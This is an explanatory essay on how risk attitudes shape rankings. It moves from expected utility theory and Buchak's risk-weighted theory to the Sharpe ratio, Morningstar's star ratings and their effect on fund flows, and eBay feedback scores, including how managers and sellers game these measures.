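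The guarantee also applies only in the long run, which may be longer than an investor has. With the Kelly stake of 25 per cent, the gambler has a 41 per cent chance of being behind after 20 tosses. *Optimal Betting* (2025) calls the Kelly strategy "rather aggressive" and describes the common practice of staking only a fraction of the recommended amount. In this game, half the Kelly stake gives up only a quarter of the growth rate and halves the swings from round to round. A cautious investor who makes that trade has a higher γ than Kelly's rule assumes, which is a difference in preference rather than an error in arithmetic.

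### Expected value and expected utility

Daniel Bernoulli made the classic argument against ranking gambles by expected money in 1738, in a paper later translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He imagined a very poor man holding a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. A ranking based only on the amounts of money would be the same for both men, so it can't support both decisions.

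Bernoulli's solution was to average the *utility* of each outcome, or how much the money is worth to the person who gets it. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth someone already has. In modern notation, du = b dx/x, where x is wealth and b is a constant, so utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. This leads to the same calculation as Kelly's rule, although Kelly was describing how a fortune grows rather than what money is worth to a person.

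In one of Bernoulli's examples, a Petersburg merchant has cargo that will be worth 10,000 rubles if it arrives from Amsterdam. Five ships in every hundred sink on the way, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. Going without insurance therefore always ranks first by expected money. If utility is logarithmic in wealth, the merchant should insure if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and anyone with more than 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell him the policy. At those levels of wealth, both gain expected utility from the contract, even though the merchant loses 300 rubles on average by buying it.

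Bernoulli also applied the idea to a puzzle now called the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays one ducat if that takes one toss, two if it takes two, four if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected payout, so the total is infinite. Yet any reasonable person would gladly sell the chance for 20 ducats. On Bernoulli's rule, the game is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

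Bernoulli chose the logarithm because he thought it suited most people. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a utility function from a person's own preferences. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- If she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
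- If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is identical (the *independence* condition).

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Her preferences determine that function except for its zero point and its unit. For instance, if she is indifferent between a sure $40 and a coin flip between nothing and $100, her utility for $40 is halfway between her utilities for nothing and for $100.

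The theorem doesn't support ranking by expected *money*. An investor who puts fund B first and one who puts A first can both satisfy all four conditions, with different utility functions. The theorem also doesn't show that utility measures pleasure or strength of desire. Buchak describes a common view among philosophers that utility is whatever quantity a person's preferences maximise on average. On that view, it makes no sense to work out someone's utilities first and then tell her what to prefer.

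People often miss the difference between money and utility. *On maximising expected value*, a post on an online forum, objects to maximising expectations with an example from the game show *Deal or No Deal*. Three boxes remain, holding $100,000, $25,000 and one cent, and the banker offers $20,000. The boxes are worth an average of about $41,700, but the offer would pay for things the contestant badly wants. Commenters replied that this counts only against maximising expected dollars, which one of them said nobody recommends. But anyone who ranks funds by expected return alone is maximising expected dollars. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, the contestant should take the offer only if she has less than about $4,900.

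Choosing a utility function is therefore a judgment that the theorem leaves open. In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes someone deciding whether to go for a walk or stay home in case deer trample her garden. Expected utility theory can't settle how many walks the garden is worth. It only requires her answer to be consistent with her other choices. Carlsmith adds that if she wants to follow the theory, her choice implies some combination of values and probabilities, even if she refuses to put numbers on either.

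### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Expected utility theory explains all aversion to risk by the shape of the utility function. Buchak argues that this treats two different reasons for caution as one. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so she prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100. Bob makes the same choice because he would rather be sure of getting something, though he values the second $50 as much as the first. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only by assuming that the second $50 matters less than the first, which is false of Bob.

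Her alternative adds a *risk function*, r(p), which is the weight a person gives to a benefit she has probability p of getting. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) illustrates it with a choice between a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of a utility of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Buchak starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by its weight. The table compares the ordinary weights with those of a cautious person for whom r(p) = p².

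| Step | Probability of getting at least this much | Ordinary weight | Weight if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 units more | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 units more | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1 unit more | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With the ordinary weights, the start-up's expected utility is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01, just above the stable job's. With the cautious weights, it is 3.10, well below the stable job's. The two people therefore choose differently, even though they agree on how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. The same cautious weights lower the charity project's average from +0.1 to −0.77.

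A defender of expected utility can reply that this counts the dislike of risk twice. If the figures for the charity measure lives or money, a cautious person can give the harm a larger negative utility. But if the figures are already utilities derived from her choices, an average of +0.1 means that she prefers to go ahead. This reply is correct for anyone who satisfies the independence condition. Buchak argues that many people don't, and that they have good reasons.

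Her main evidence is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. In the second, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.10 u($5m) is greater than 0.11 u($1m), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, Buchak's theory produces both preferences.

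Buchak also cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about smaller bets. If someone maximises expected utility, never gains more utility from an extra dollar as she gets richer, and would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 no matter how wealthy she was, then she must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount of money. Plenty of people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second if the prize were a billion dollars.

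These examples show that expected utility is a poor description of how people choose, but people could be choosing badly. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms extended the theory to personal probabilities, decided that his own answers to Allais's problem were mistaken and revised them to fit the axioms, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts. Another way to save the theory is to redescribe the outcomes, so that ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than just ending up with nothing. This removes the contradiction, but only by adding something to the outcome that Allais's chooser may not care about.

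The case against Buchak is stronger when choices come in sequence. Suppose the cautious person who satisfies Allais's pattern faces his second choice in two stages. First, he has an 89 per cent chance of getting $1 million. Otherwise, he chooses between a sure $1 million and a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. Beforehand, he prefers to plan on the sure million, so he would pay a small fee to commit himself to it. But if he reaches the second stage, the gamble is worth about 1.65 under his own risk function and the million is worth 1, so he would pay another fee to get out of the commitment. Whatever happens, he ends up poorer than if he had paid neither fee.

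He could avoid the loss by foreseeing his change of mind, or by sticking to his plan. Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* that no argument of this or any other kind shows that only maximisers of expected utility are rational. As Ahmed notes in a review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she accepts that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preferences and denies only that it is necessary. Work on the theory continues, including Easwaran's *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026).

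Carlsmith's best argument for expected utility concerns decisions that affect many people. A thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one for certain, chosen at random, or take a 1 per cent chance of saving them all. With r(p) = p² and every life counting equally, the gamble is worth only a tenth of a life, so a cautious rescuer saves one person. But the gamble gives each of the thousand a 1 per cent chance of survival instead of 0.1 per cent, so they would all want the rescuer to take it. This is a powerful objection to risk aversion about the number of lives saved, but it has little bearing on Bob or the start-up, where the cautious person is the one affected by the result.

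## Risk-adjusted scores and the risks they leave out

To rank funds by return minus a penalty for variance, an investor has to choose γ, the risk aversion parameter. The *Sharpe ratio* seems to spare her that choice. It divides a fund's average return above a safe rate, such as the interest on Treasury bills, by the standard deviation of that excess return:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of excess return.

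The economist William Sharpe introduced the Sharpe ratio in 1966 to judge mutual funds. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) calls it one of the most common measures of portfolio performance.

The formula has no γ because it assumes that investors can adjust their risk by borrowing or lending. With a safe rate of 3 per cent, fund C in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.67 and fund B has 0.50. An investor willing to take more risk than C carries can borrow as much as she owns and put everything into C. Her expected return is then 11 per cent with a standard deviation of 12, while B offers 9 per cent for the same risk. *Morningstar's Risk-adjusted Ratings* (Sharpe, 1998) explains that under these conditions the fund with the highest ratio is best for every investor, however much she dislikes risk.

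The conditions are demanding. The investor must be able to borrow and lend at one fixed rate and must hold only one risky fund, and past returns must be a good guide to future ones. Few households can borrow as cheaply as a government. An investor who cannot borrow, and whose γ is between 0.79 and 3.7, should choose B even though C has the higher ratio. The ranking also depends on the safe rate, with B overtaking C when that rate is above 5 per cent.

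A ranking still reflects an attitude to risk when its formula leaves out γ, the risk-aversion parameter. In *Risk-Adjusted Performance Measures and Implied Risk Attitudes*, Plantinga and de Groot compared rankings by several measures with the rankings that investors with different preferences would make. The Sharpe ratio corresponded to low risk aversion.

### A record without the crash

Suppose a strategy has a 99 per cent chance each month of earning 1 per cent above the safe rate, and a 1 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent. Funds are commonly rated on three years of monthly returns, and the table shows what an investor would find in a record of that length. The ratios are annual, calculated by multiplying the monthly ratio by the square root of 12.

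| Crashes in 36 months | Share of records | Average monthly return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1.00% | 0 | Infinite |
| One | 25% | 0.14% | 5.1% | 0.09 |
| Two | 4% | −0.72% | 7.1% | −0.35 |
| Long-run values | | 0.69% | 3.1% | 0.77 |

The true ratio is a respectable 0.77, but no three-year record can give a ratio close to that. Most three-year records show no risk at all, and the rest make the strategy look mediocre or worse. Ten years of data don't reliably solve this, because about 30 per cent of ten-year records also contain no crash.

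A worthless strategy can look just as good. If the chance of a crash in any month were one in 30, the strategy would lose money on average, yet about 30 per cent of the funds following it would get through three years without a crash and tie for first place.

Managers can produce returns like these by selling insurance against rare events. A *put option* gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so the seller collects a small premium and pays out if the market falls far enough. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* story about Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Its strategy appears to have relied partly on selling puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million. The fund's manager had reportedly told the museum that the fund could guarantee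 1 to 2 per cent a month in flat or rising markets, and could lose money only if the underlying shares dropped by more than 30 per cent.

### The returns that maximise the ratio

A longer record would reveal the crashes, but the standard deviation would still count unusually high returns as risk. If a fund beats the safe rate by 5 per cent in bad years and 9 per cent in good ones, and both are equally common, its average excess return is 7 per cent and its standard deviation is 2, so its ratio is 3.5. If a second fund beats the safe rate by 5 per cent in the same bad years and 25 per cent in the good ones, its average is 15 and its standard deviation is 10, so its ratio is 1.5. The second fund does as well as the first in bad years and better in good ones, but gets less than half the score.

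Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the coming year. She buys that half and bets against the other. On American data for 1981 to 1999, she would have earned about 64 per cent a year and never had a losing year. Her Sharpe ratio would have been 4.26. If she had thrown away everything above her worst year's gain, the ratio would have been infinite, because her returns would no longer have varied from year to year.

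They then work out the best pattern of returns for a manager with no foresight, who can trade contracts on how the market turns out. Suppose outcome *i* has probability pᵢ, and let qᵢ be the price of a contract that pays one dollar in that outcome, scaled so that all the prices add up to 1. Fixing the average excess return at m and minimising the variance, for a strategy that costs nothing to set up, gives

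excess return in outcome i = m + k(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ),

where k = m/S² and S is the highest ratio the manager can reach, given by

S² = (sum of qᵢ²/pᵢ) − 1.

People need money most in a crash, so they pay more than the odds justify for a dollar that arrives then. This makes q/p high in a crash and low in a boom, so a manager who follows the formula takes her losses in a crash. Her gain in a boom can never exceed m + k, because q/p cannot be negative. If returns follow a bell curve, q/p has no upper limit, so her potential losses are unlimited.

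The ratio itself improves only modestly. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.450 from 1926 to 2000, and the best strategy would have raised it to 0.474 if returns were normally distributed. In a more favourable example, where the index has an expected return 10 percentage points above the safe rate and a volatility of 15 per cent, the ratio rises from 0.631 to 0.748. An index fund would need to earn about two percentage points more a year to match that ratio. When returns are measured over one month instead of one year, the ratio rises only from 0.192 to 0.194.

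A manager can get most of the annual gain in the ratio with two ordinary options. She holds the index and sells call options, which give away part of any rise above a fixed price, and put options, which make her cover losses below a fixed price. For each dollar in the index, she sells 0.77 calls with the fixed price set 12 per cent above today's and 2.58 puts with it set 12 per cent below. This raises the ratio to 0.743. Once the index falls past the lower price, she loses $3.58 for each further dollar lost on the index.

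Goetzmann and colleagues conclude that, for a given expected return, high Sharpe ratios come from regular, modest profits and an occasional crash. That is too strong as a general rule, since the analyst with perfect foresight also has a high ratio and never crashes. The conclusion also depends on how market returns are distributed. In their example with a log-Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the best strategy cuts off both extreme losses and extreme gains. The more robust finding is that a manager can raise the ratio without skill and without doing anything her investors would want.

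She can also improve her score by adjusting her risk to her record so far, whatever the prospects of the investments she is buying. If her average excess return is negative halfway through the period, it helps to borrow heavily and take more risk, because her score has little further to fall. After a good start, it helps to keep her expected return close to its past average.

### A measure that resists manipulation

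In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002), the same four economists looked for a score that managers could not game, since managers have an incentive to game any measure investors use to judge them. Rácz explains that a manager can improve a traditional score just by knowing the assessor's formula, but needs real information or skill to raise a manipulation-proof one.

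Their measure averages a power utility function over the fund's history. For monthly returns,

score = [12 / (1 − γ)] × ln{average of [(1 + fund return) / (1 + safe return)]^(1 − γ)}.

The 12 converts the result to an annual rate. As γ approaches 1, the score becomes the average growth rate of wealth relative to the safe asset, which the Kelly criterion maximises.

The formula blocks the tricks that work on the Sharpe ratio. A higher return in any month raises the score, so throwing away gains never helps. Extra volatility with no extra return lowers the expected score. Because each month enters the average separately, a manager's best choice for next month does not depend on her results so far, so a bad start gives her no reason to gamble.

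The measure works only if γ is set so that someone with no special information would do best by holding the benchmark, such as a broad share index. That value is roughly the benchmark's expected excess return divided by its variance. For an index with an expected excess return of 10 per cent and a volatility of 15 per cent, it is 0.10/0.0225, or about 4.4. If an assessor used γ = 3 instead, an unskilled manager could raise her expected score from about 6.6 to 7.4 per cent by borrowing to hold one and a half times as much of the index. The guarantee also requires that market prices offer no bargains to people without special information.

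This γ describes the market, but an investor reading the score may be much more cautious or much bolder. So even a score that managers can't manipulate may rank funds wrongly for her.

The formula also cannot account for a crash that is missing from the data. With γ = 3, the strategy with a 1 per cent monthly chance of losing 30 per cent has a long-run score of 5.5 per cent. A fund that earns a steady 0.6 per cent above the safe rate every month scores 7.2 per cent, so it should rank higher. But in the 70 per cent of three-year records without a crash, the riskier strategy scores 11.9 per cent and ranks first. The measure is still an improvement, because the riskier strategy's score is no longer infinite and a single crash lowers it to −5.8 per cent.

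Paying managers by results is risky even when the measure is sound. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* finds that managers without skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance and capture a sizable share of the fees intended for skilled managers. This remains true when investors postpone payment, take back bonuses or impose penalties for poor results.

### Morningstar's star rating

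The risk-adjusted score that ordinary investors are most likely to see is the star rating from Morningstar, an American investment research company. Morningstar (2023) sets out the calculation in its guide to the rating:

1. For each month, it works out the fund's total return, including reinvested dividends, and adjusts it for the safe rate: excess return = (1 + fund return)/(1 + safe return) − 1.
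2. It combines the monthly figures over three, five and ten years, where the fund is old enough: risk-adjusted return = [average of (1 + excess return)⁻²]⁻⁶ − 1.
3. It ranks the fund by this figure against others in its category, such as European high-yield bonds. The top 10 per cent get five stars, the next 22.5 per cent four, the next 35 per cent three, the next 22.5 per cent two and the last 10 per cent one.
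4. It averages the stars for the different periods and rounds to a whole number. A fund with ten years of returns has weights of 50 per cent on the ten-year rating, 30 per cent on the five-year and 20 per cent on the three-year.

Recent results have more influence than the weights in the last step show, because the latest three years count in all three ratings. If every month had equal influence within its period, those years would make up about 53 per cent of the total.

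The choice of −2 as the exponent is the judgment about risk. Morningstar sets its own gamma to 2, which corresponds to γ = 3 here because its scale starts one unit lower. An investor with γ = 3 would be indifferent between a fund that returns −4, 2 or 8 per cent each month with equal probability and one that always returns 1.65 per cent. The risky fund averages 2 per cent, so she would give up 0.35 percentage points a month for certainty. With γ = 3, the manipulation-proof score is the logarithm of one plus Morningstar's figure, so the two always rank funds in the same order.

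Morningstar justifies using a single value of γ partly by assuming that wealth doesn't change people's attitude to risk. Even if that is right, two people with the same wealth may differ in how much risk they will accept, and the stars cannot reflect this. In the guide's example, five funds all have three stars and "average" returns, but the risk penalty takes 3.0 percentage points off one fund's return and 0.9 off another's. An investor with a higher γ than Morningstar's would have good reason to prefer the second, but she couldn't identify it from the stars alone.

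Morningstar's ratings also leave out differences in risk between categories. Morningstar compares funds only with close substitutes because it wants the rating to reflect the manager's skill more than how the whole market performs. That aim is sensible, but a five-star fund in emerging markets may be far riskier than a two-star fund in government bonds, so investors need some other way to decide how much to put in each category.

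Morningstar gives two reasons for not using the Sharpe ratio. The standard deviation treats gains and losses alike, and the ratio can favour the more volatile fund when funds do worse than the safe rate. If two funds both trail the safe rate by 5 per cent, with standard deviations of 10 and 20 per cent, their ratios are −0.5 and −0.25, so the more volatile fund ranks higher. Many investors find this absurd. Sharpe defends it for an investor who can combine a fund with safe lending. If she had put half her money in the volatile fund and lent the rest at the safe rate, she would have had the same standard deviation as with all of it in the calmer fund, but would have trailed the safe rate by only 2.5 per cent. The defence fails for someone who puts all her money in one fund. Stutzer observes more generally in *The Ratings Game* that different ratings reflect different notions of risk.

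### Sharpe's critique of the earlier formula

Morningstar used a different formula in the 1990s, and Sharpe examined it closely. It measured return as the growth of a dollar in the fund minus the growth of a dollar in Treasury bills. It measured risk as the average monthly shortfall against Treasury bills, with every month that beat them counted as zero. Morningstar divided each figure by a base for the fund's peer group and subtracted:

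rating = return / return base − risk / risk base.

The risk base was the group's average risk. The return base was the group's average return, or the return on Treasury bills if that was higher. The exchange rate between return and risk was the return base divided by the risk base, so it changed with the market. Suppose the average fund had beaten Treasury bills by 30 percentage points over three years, with an average monthly shortfall of 1.5 per cent. One more point of monthly shortfall would then cancel 20 points of return. If the average fund had beaten them by 60 points, the same extra shortfall would cancel 40 points, doubling the penalty for risk even if investors disliked risk no more than before.

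Sharpe's main objection was that the formula leads to extreme choices. When an investor moves money from Treasury bills into a fund, her excess return and her shortfall both grow in proportion to the amount she moves. If the first unit of risk is worth taking, so is every other, and she should borrow as much as she can to invest in the fund. Otherwise she should hold only Treasury bills. Investors usually choose something in between. A penalty on variance allows for this, because doubling the amount at risk quadruples the penalty.

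In practice, Morningstar's old formula often ranked funds much as the Sharpe ratio did. For 1,286 diversified share funds between 1994 and 1996, a good period for the market, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.986. Sharpe expected more disagreement after poor periods, when the return on Treasury bills replaced the group average in Morningstar's formula.

He also thought that neither measure suited people who hold several funds, although Morningstar produced its rankings for just this purpose. What matters to them is how much a fund adds to the risk of the whole portfolio, which depends heavily on its correlation with the other funds. Suppose an investor's present fund has an excess return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 15, and she wants to move half her money into one of these two:

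| New fund | Excess return | Standard deviation | Correlation with present fund | Own Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio of the half-and-half portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 12% | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Y | 4% | 12% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Fund X has the higher ratio, but Y makes the better portfolio because its bad months come at different times from those of the fund she already owns. A rating calculated for each fund separately leaves this out. Sharpe advised against continuing to search for an ideal universal measure, and he did not exempt his own ratio. He preferred estimating each fund's likely risks and returns and building the portfolio from those.

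### How investors use the stars

Sharpe cited a finding that as much as 90 per cent of new money in stock funds in 1995 went to funds with four or five stars. But investors may have chosen those funds for their high past returns, which they can see without any rating. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effects of ratings and past returns in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* They studied 3,432 actively managed American stock funds, with nearly 250,000 monthly observations from July 1997 to December 2011. They measured flows as the change in a fund's assets that its returns did not explain.

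Over those years, five-star funds attracted $656 billion. Ben-David and colleagues compared them with equally large groups of funds that ranked highest on other measures, which attracted between $274 billion and $326 billion. One of these measures was *alpha* under the Capital Asset Pricing Model (CAPM), the part of a fund's return that its exposure to the overall market does not explain. The next table shows average monthly flows.

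| Funds ranked by | Top funds with net inflows | Flow to top funds ($ million) | Flow to top funds (% of assets) | Gap between top and bottom funds (% of assets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar stars | 67.3% | 37.3 | 1.15 | 2.68 |
| Unadjusted return | 61.7% | 18.8 | 0.99 | 2.85 |
| CAPM alpha | 60.3% | 18.0 | 0.93 | 2.84 |

The dollar gap in flows between the best and worst funds was much larger for stars than for the other measures. Part of that difference probably comes from size, since five-star funds were more than twice as large as the average fund. As a percentage of assets, the gap was slightly smaller for stars. Further tests give clearer evidence that stars matter. In a model that already included ten years of monthly returns, ratings explained another 7 per cent of the variation in flows, or 11 per cent when larger funds were weighted more heavily.

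### Do investors adjust for market risk?

Two influential papers from 2016 had reached a more flattering conclusion about investors. Barber, Huang and Odean found that flows respond much less to returns from a fund's market exposure than to its alpha. Berk and van Binsbergen found that the direction of flows matches the sign of alpha better under the CAPM than under other models. On this reading, investors know that a fund may do well just because the market rose, and they don't reward its manager for that.

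Ben-David and colleagues reproduced the first result and then challenged it. In the real data, the response to market-related returns was 0.24, compared with 0.84 for alpha. They ran the same test on simulated investors who look only at total returns and stars, and so don't adjust for market risk themselves. It gave 0.29 and 0.81, statistically indistinguishable from the real figures.

This probably happens because market-related returns differ most between funds in months when the market moves sharply, and investors respond least to performance in those same months. A regression that pools all months gives these a lot of weight, so investors appear to discount market returns. When the simulated investors followed total returns alone, the response was 0.33, and the difference from the real data was statistically significant. The stars are therefore needed to reproduce the result fully.

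Arguing against Berk and van Binsbergen, they showed that a five-star rating correctly predicted the direction of flows 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for CAPM alpha. This comparison somewhat favours the stars, because few funds have five stars while far more have a positive alpha. With a cut-off of three stars, the figure was 61.0 per cent, not significantly better than CAPM. The equal-sized groups in the table are a fairer test, and there the stars still do better on the share of top funds with inflows.

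These results show that the earlier tests cannot distinguish investors who adjust for market risk from investors who follow returns and ratings. The results don't prove that nobody adjusts for market risk.

A change in Morningstar's method provides more direct evidence. Until June 2002, Morningstar ranked all American share funds together, so a mediocre fund could earn many stars because its investment style, such as buying shares in small companies, was doing well. It then began ranking funds within nine styles, defined by company size and by whether the fund favours cheap or fast-growing companies. That month 54 per cent of funds changed rating, compared with about 11 per cent in a normal month.

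Ratings explained an additional 4.2 per cent of the variation in flows before the change and 4.5 per cent after it. The difference should have been larger if investors had wanted a rating adjusted for style. The effect of style on flows fell from 3.4 per cent to 1.0 per cent. Ben-David and colleagues also compared each fund's stars in the three months before the change with the ones it would receive in June. Money followed the current stars, so investors were not making the style adjustment for themselves.

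They conclude that investors follow Morningstar blindly, but an investor who trusts an expert to choose the method would behave the same way, and that trust may be reasonable for someone with little time or training. Such an investor still takes on Morningstar's judgments about risk. Five-star funds in the sample moved by about 0.91 per cent for each 1 per cent move in the market, compared with 1.11 per cent for one-star funds. Investors who picked funds by their stars therefore tended to end up with less market risk, whether or not they had thought about how much they wanted.

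## Transaction ratings on online marketplaces

Customers supply the ratings on an online marketplace, whereas Morningstar calculates its stars from a fund's returns. Each customer judges a single purchase, ride or job. The platform combines these judgments and shows the result to the next customer, who often knows nothing else about the seller.

Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, describes how the auction site eBay does this. After a sale, the buyer has 60 days to rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative. eBay then publishes two numbers:

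feedback score = positive ratings − negative ratings

percentage positive = positive ratings / (positive ratings + negative ratings).

The feedback score covers the seller's whole history and the percentage covers the past twelve months. Neutral ratings affect neither. One computer seller in Tadelis's chapter had a feedback score of 21,814 and 99.2 per cent positive feedback.

The feedback score and the percentage of positive ratings can rank sellers differently. A seller with 1,000 positive and 100 negative ratings in the past year has a feedback score of 900 and is 91 per cent positive, while one with 500 positives and no negatives has a score of 500 and is 100 per cent positive. In the feedback score, one satisfied customer makes up for one cheated customer, so it mostly measures how much someone has sold. The percentage is stricter, since a seller at 99 per cent needs 99 new positive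 ratings to make up for one negative.

### What a single rating combines

A buyer has to fit the quality of the item, the speed of delivery and the price into one rating. UNDP chooses the weights in the Human Development Index, but on eBay each buyer chooses their own, and nobody records them. One buyer may give a negative rating for a late parcel and another for a fake handbag, while a third forgives a fault because the item was cheap. Someone who needs a present by Friday can't tell from a score of 98 per cent positive whether the negative ratings were about late parcels. eBay lets buyers add star ratings for aspects of a sale, and its profile pages show their written comments, but these take longer to read than a percentage.

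Other platforms set the weights themselves. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming. Employers rated each worker from one to five stars on six dimensions. Skills and quality of work each counted for 20 per cent of the overall score, while availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation each counted for 15 per cent. A worker could therefore make up for losing three stars on quality by gaining two stars on both communication and cooperation. An employer who needs working code might give quality more weight.

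Averaging stars also requires a judgment about how much worse a terrible experience is than a slightly disappointing one. A driver with 95 five-star trips and 5 one-star trips has an average of 4.8. So does a driver with 80 five-star trips and 20 four-star trips. If the first driver ran red lights on his five bad trips and the second talked too much on his twenty, few passengers would consider them equally good. The average counts one frightening ride the same as four rides with a talkative driver, because one star is four steps below five and four stars is one step below.

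### Counting sales instead of money

eBay's percentage also gives every sale the same weight, whatever its price. Suppose a seller honours 200 sales of $5 each, then takes $1,000 for a camera and never sends it. If every buyer leaves a rating, he is 99.5 per cent positive. But his customers paid him $2,000 in total, and he honoured only half of that.

A second seller makes the same 201 sales. She sends the camera but cheats on 20 of the $5 sales.

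| Seller | Sales honoured | Percentage positive | Money honoured | Share of money honoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats on the camera | 200 of 201 | 99.5% | $1,000 of $2,000 | 50% |
| Cheats on 20 small sales | 181 of 201 | 90.0% | $1,900 of $2,000 | 95% |

eBay's percentage puts the first seller well ahead, although he took ten times as much from his customers. The second seller comes out ahead if the camera counts for more than 20 small sales. The percentage counts it as one, and weighting by value counts it as 200. A sensible buyer might choose a weight in between, because a seller who cheats 20 people is probably not making honest mistakes.

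Feedback can be weighted by value in practice. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied already averages each worker's scores in proportion to the dollar value of the projects. But weighting wouldn't have helped the person who bought the camera. The seller had honoured every earlier sale, so his record was perfect by count and by value. None of those sales had been large enough to tempt him to cheat, just as a fund's three-year record may not include a crash. His largest earlier sale was for $5, and the buyer would have learned more from that figure than from either score.

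Weighting a seller's ratings by sale price makes more difference if the seller misbehaves more on expensive items. For the Microsoft Research report *Relating Reputation and Money in On-line Markets* (2008), Swaminathan, Cattelan and colleagues collected about 10 million marketplace transactions and found that items with negative feedback had similar prices to other items. Weighting may therefore make little difference to a typical seller's score. Fraud, however, seems to involve larger sales. Swaminathan, Cattelan and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which people who reported auction fraud had lost $1,331 on average, while Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), mention a set of eBay data in which the median item sold for less than $15. People are more likely to report large losses, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but they suggest that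 sellers earn most of their ratings on much smaller sales than the ones fraud victims report.

### Buying a reputation

If a one-cent sale earns the same rating as a $1,000 sale, a seller can buy a good reputation cheaply. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan, of the University of California, Berkeley, found an active market in such ratings on eBay. According to a university press release, *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), they counted 6,526 listings by 526 sellers between June and December 2005 that seemed intended only to raise feedback scores. More than three-quarters of these led to a sale.

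Over 80 per cent of the listings offered an item for immediate purchase at one cent. eBay charged 30 cents for such a listing, so the seller lost 29 cents on each sale in exchange for the chance of a positive rating. Buyers had the same chance, because buyers and sellers rated each other and eBay combined the ratings a person received in both roles. Brown and Morgan bought a one-cent electronic book from three different sellers and received a three-page file advising them to buy 100 nearly free items to get a score of 100 within days.

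One seller posted 304 of these offers, at a net loss of $87.64. When his score reached 598, all from positive feedback, he began offering plots of undeveloped land, with opening bids from $2,200 to $6,000. He received no positive feedback for the land. The lack of positive feedback doesn't prove fraud, since some buyers never leave ratings, but his earlier ratings gave buyers almost no reason to trust him with thousands of dollars.

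### Reputation as a sum of money

Swaminathan and colleagues proposed replacing the count of satisfied customers with an amount in dollars. Their *sales limit* is the total value of sales a seller can have pending at one time without being able to profit from cheating on all of them. In the simplest version, where the seller gets credit for all the costs of a sale,

sales limit = verified costs of honoured sales − price of goods in failed sales + reimbursement fund.

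Verified costs include the marketplace's fees and charges, such as shipping and insurance, that the marketplace can confirm. The reimbursement fund is money the seller deposits to compensate buyers she cheats.

By the report's estimate, eBay's fees are about a twentieth of the price, so the seller in the camera example would have paid $50 in fees on his 200 small sales. With no other verified costs and no deposit, his limit would be $50. A buyer about to send him $1,000 would see that the price was 20 times the limit and could ask him to deposit the other $950. The land seller's 304 penny offers would have added only about $90 to his limit.

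Basing the sales limit on costs instead of prices protects it from fake sales. If two accomplices pretend to trade an item for $10,000, a rating weighted by value improves as though the trade were real, but the sales limit rises only by the fee of about $500. The seller could then cheat people out of that amount without exceeding the limit, but would only recover the cost of the fake sale.

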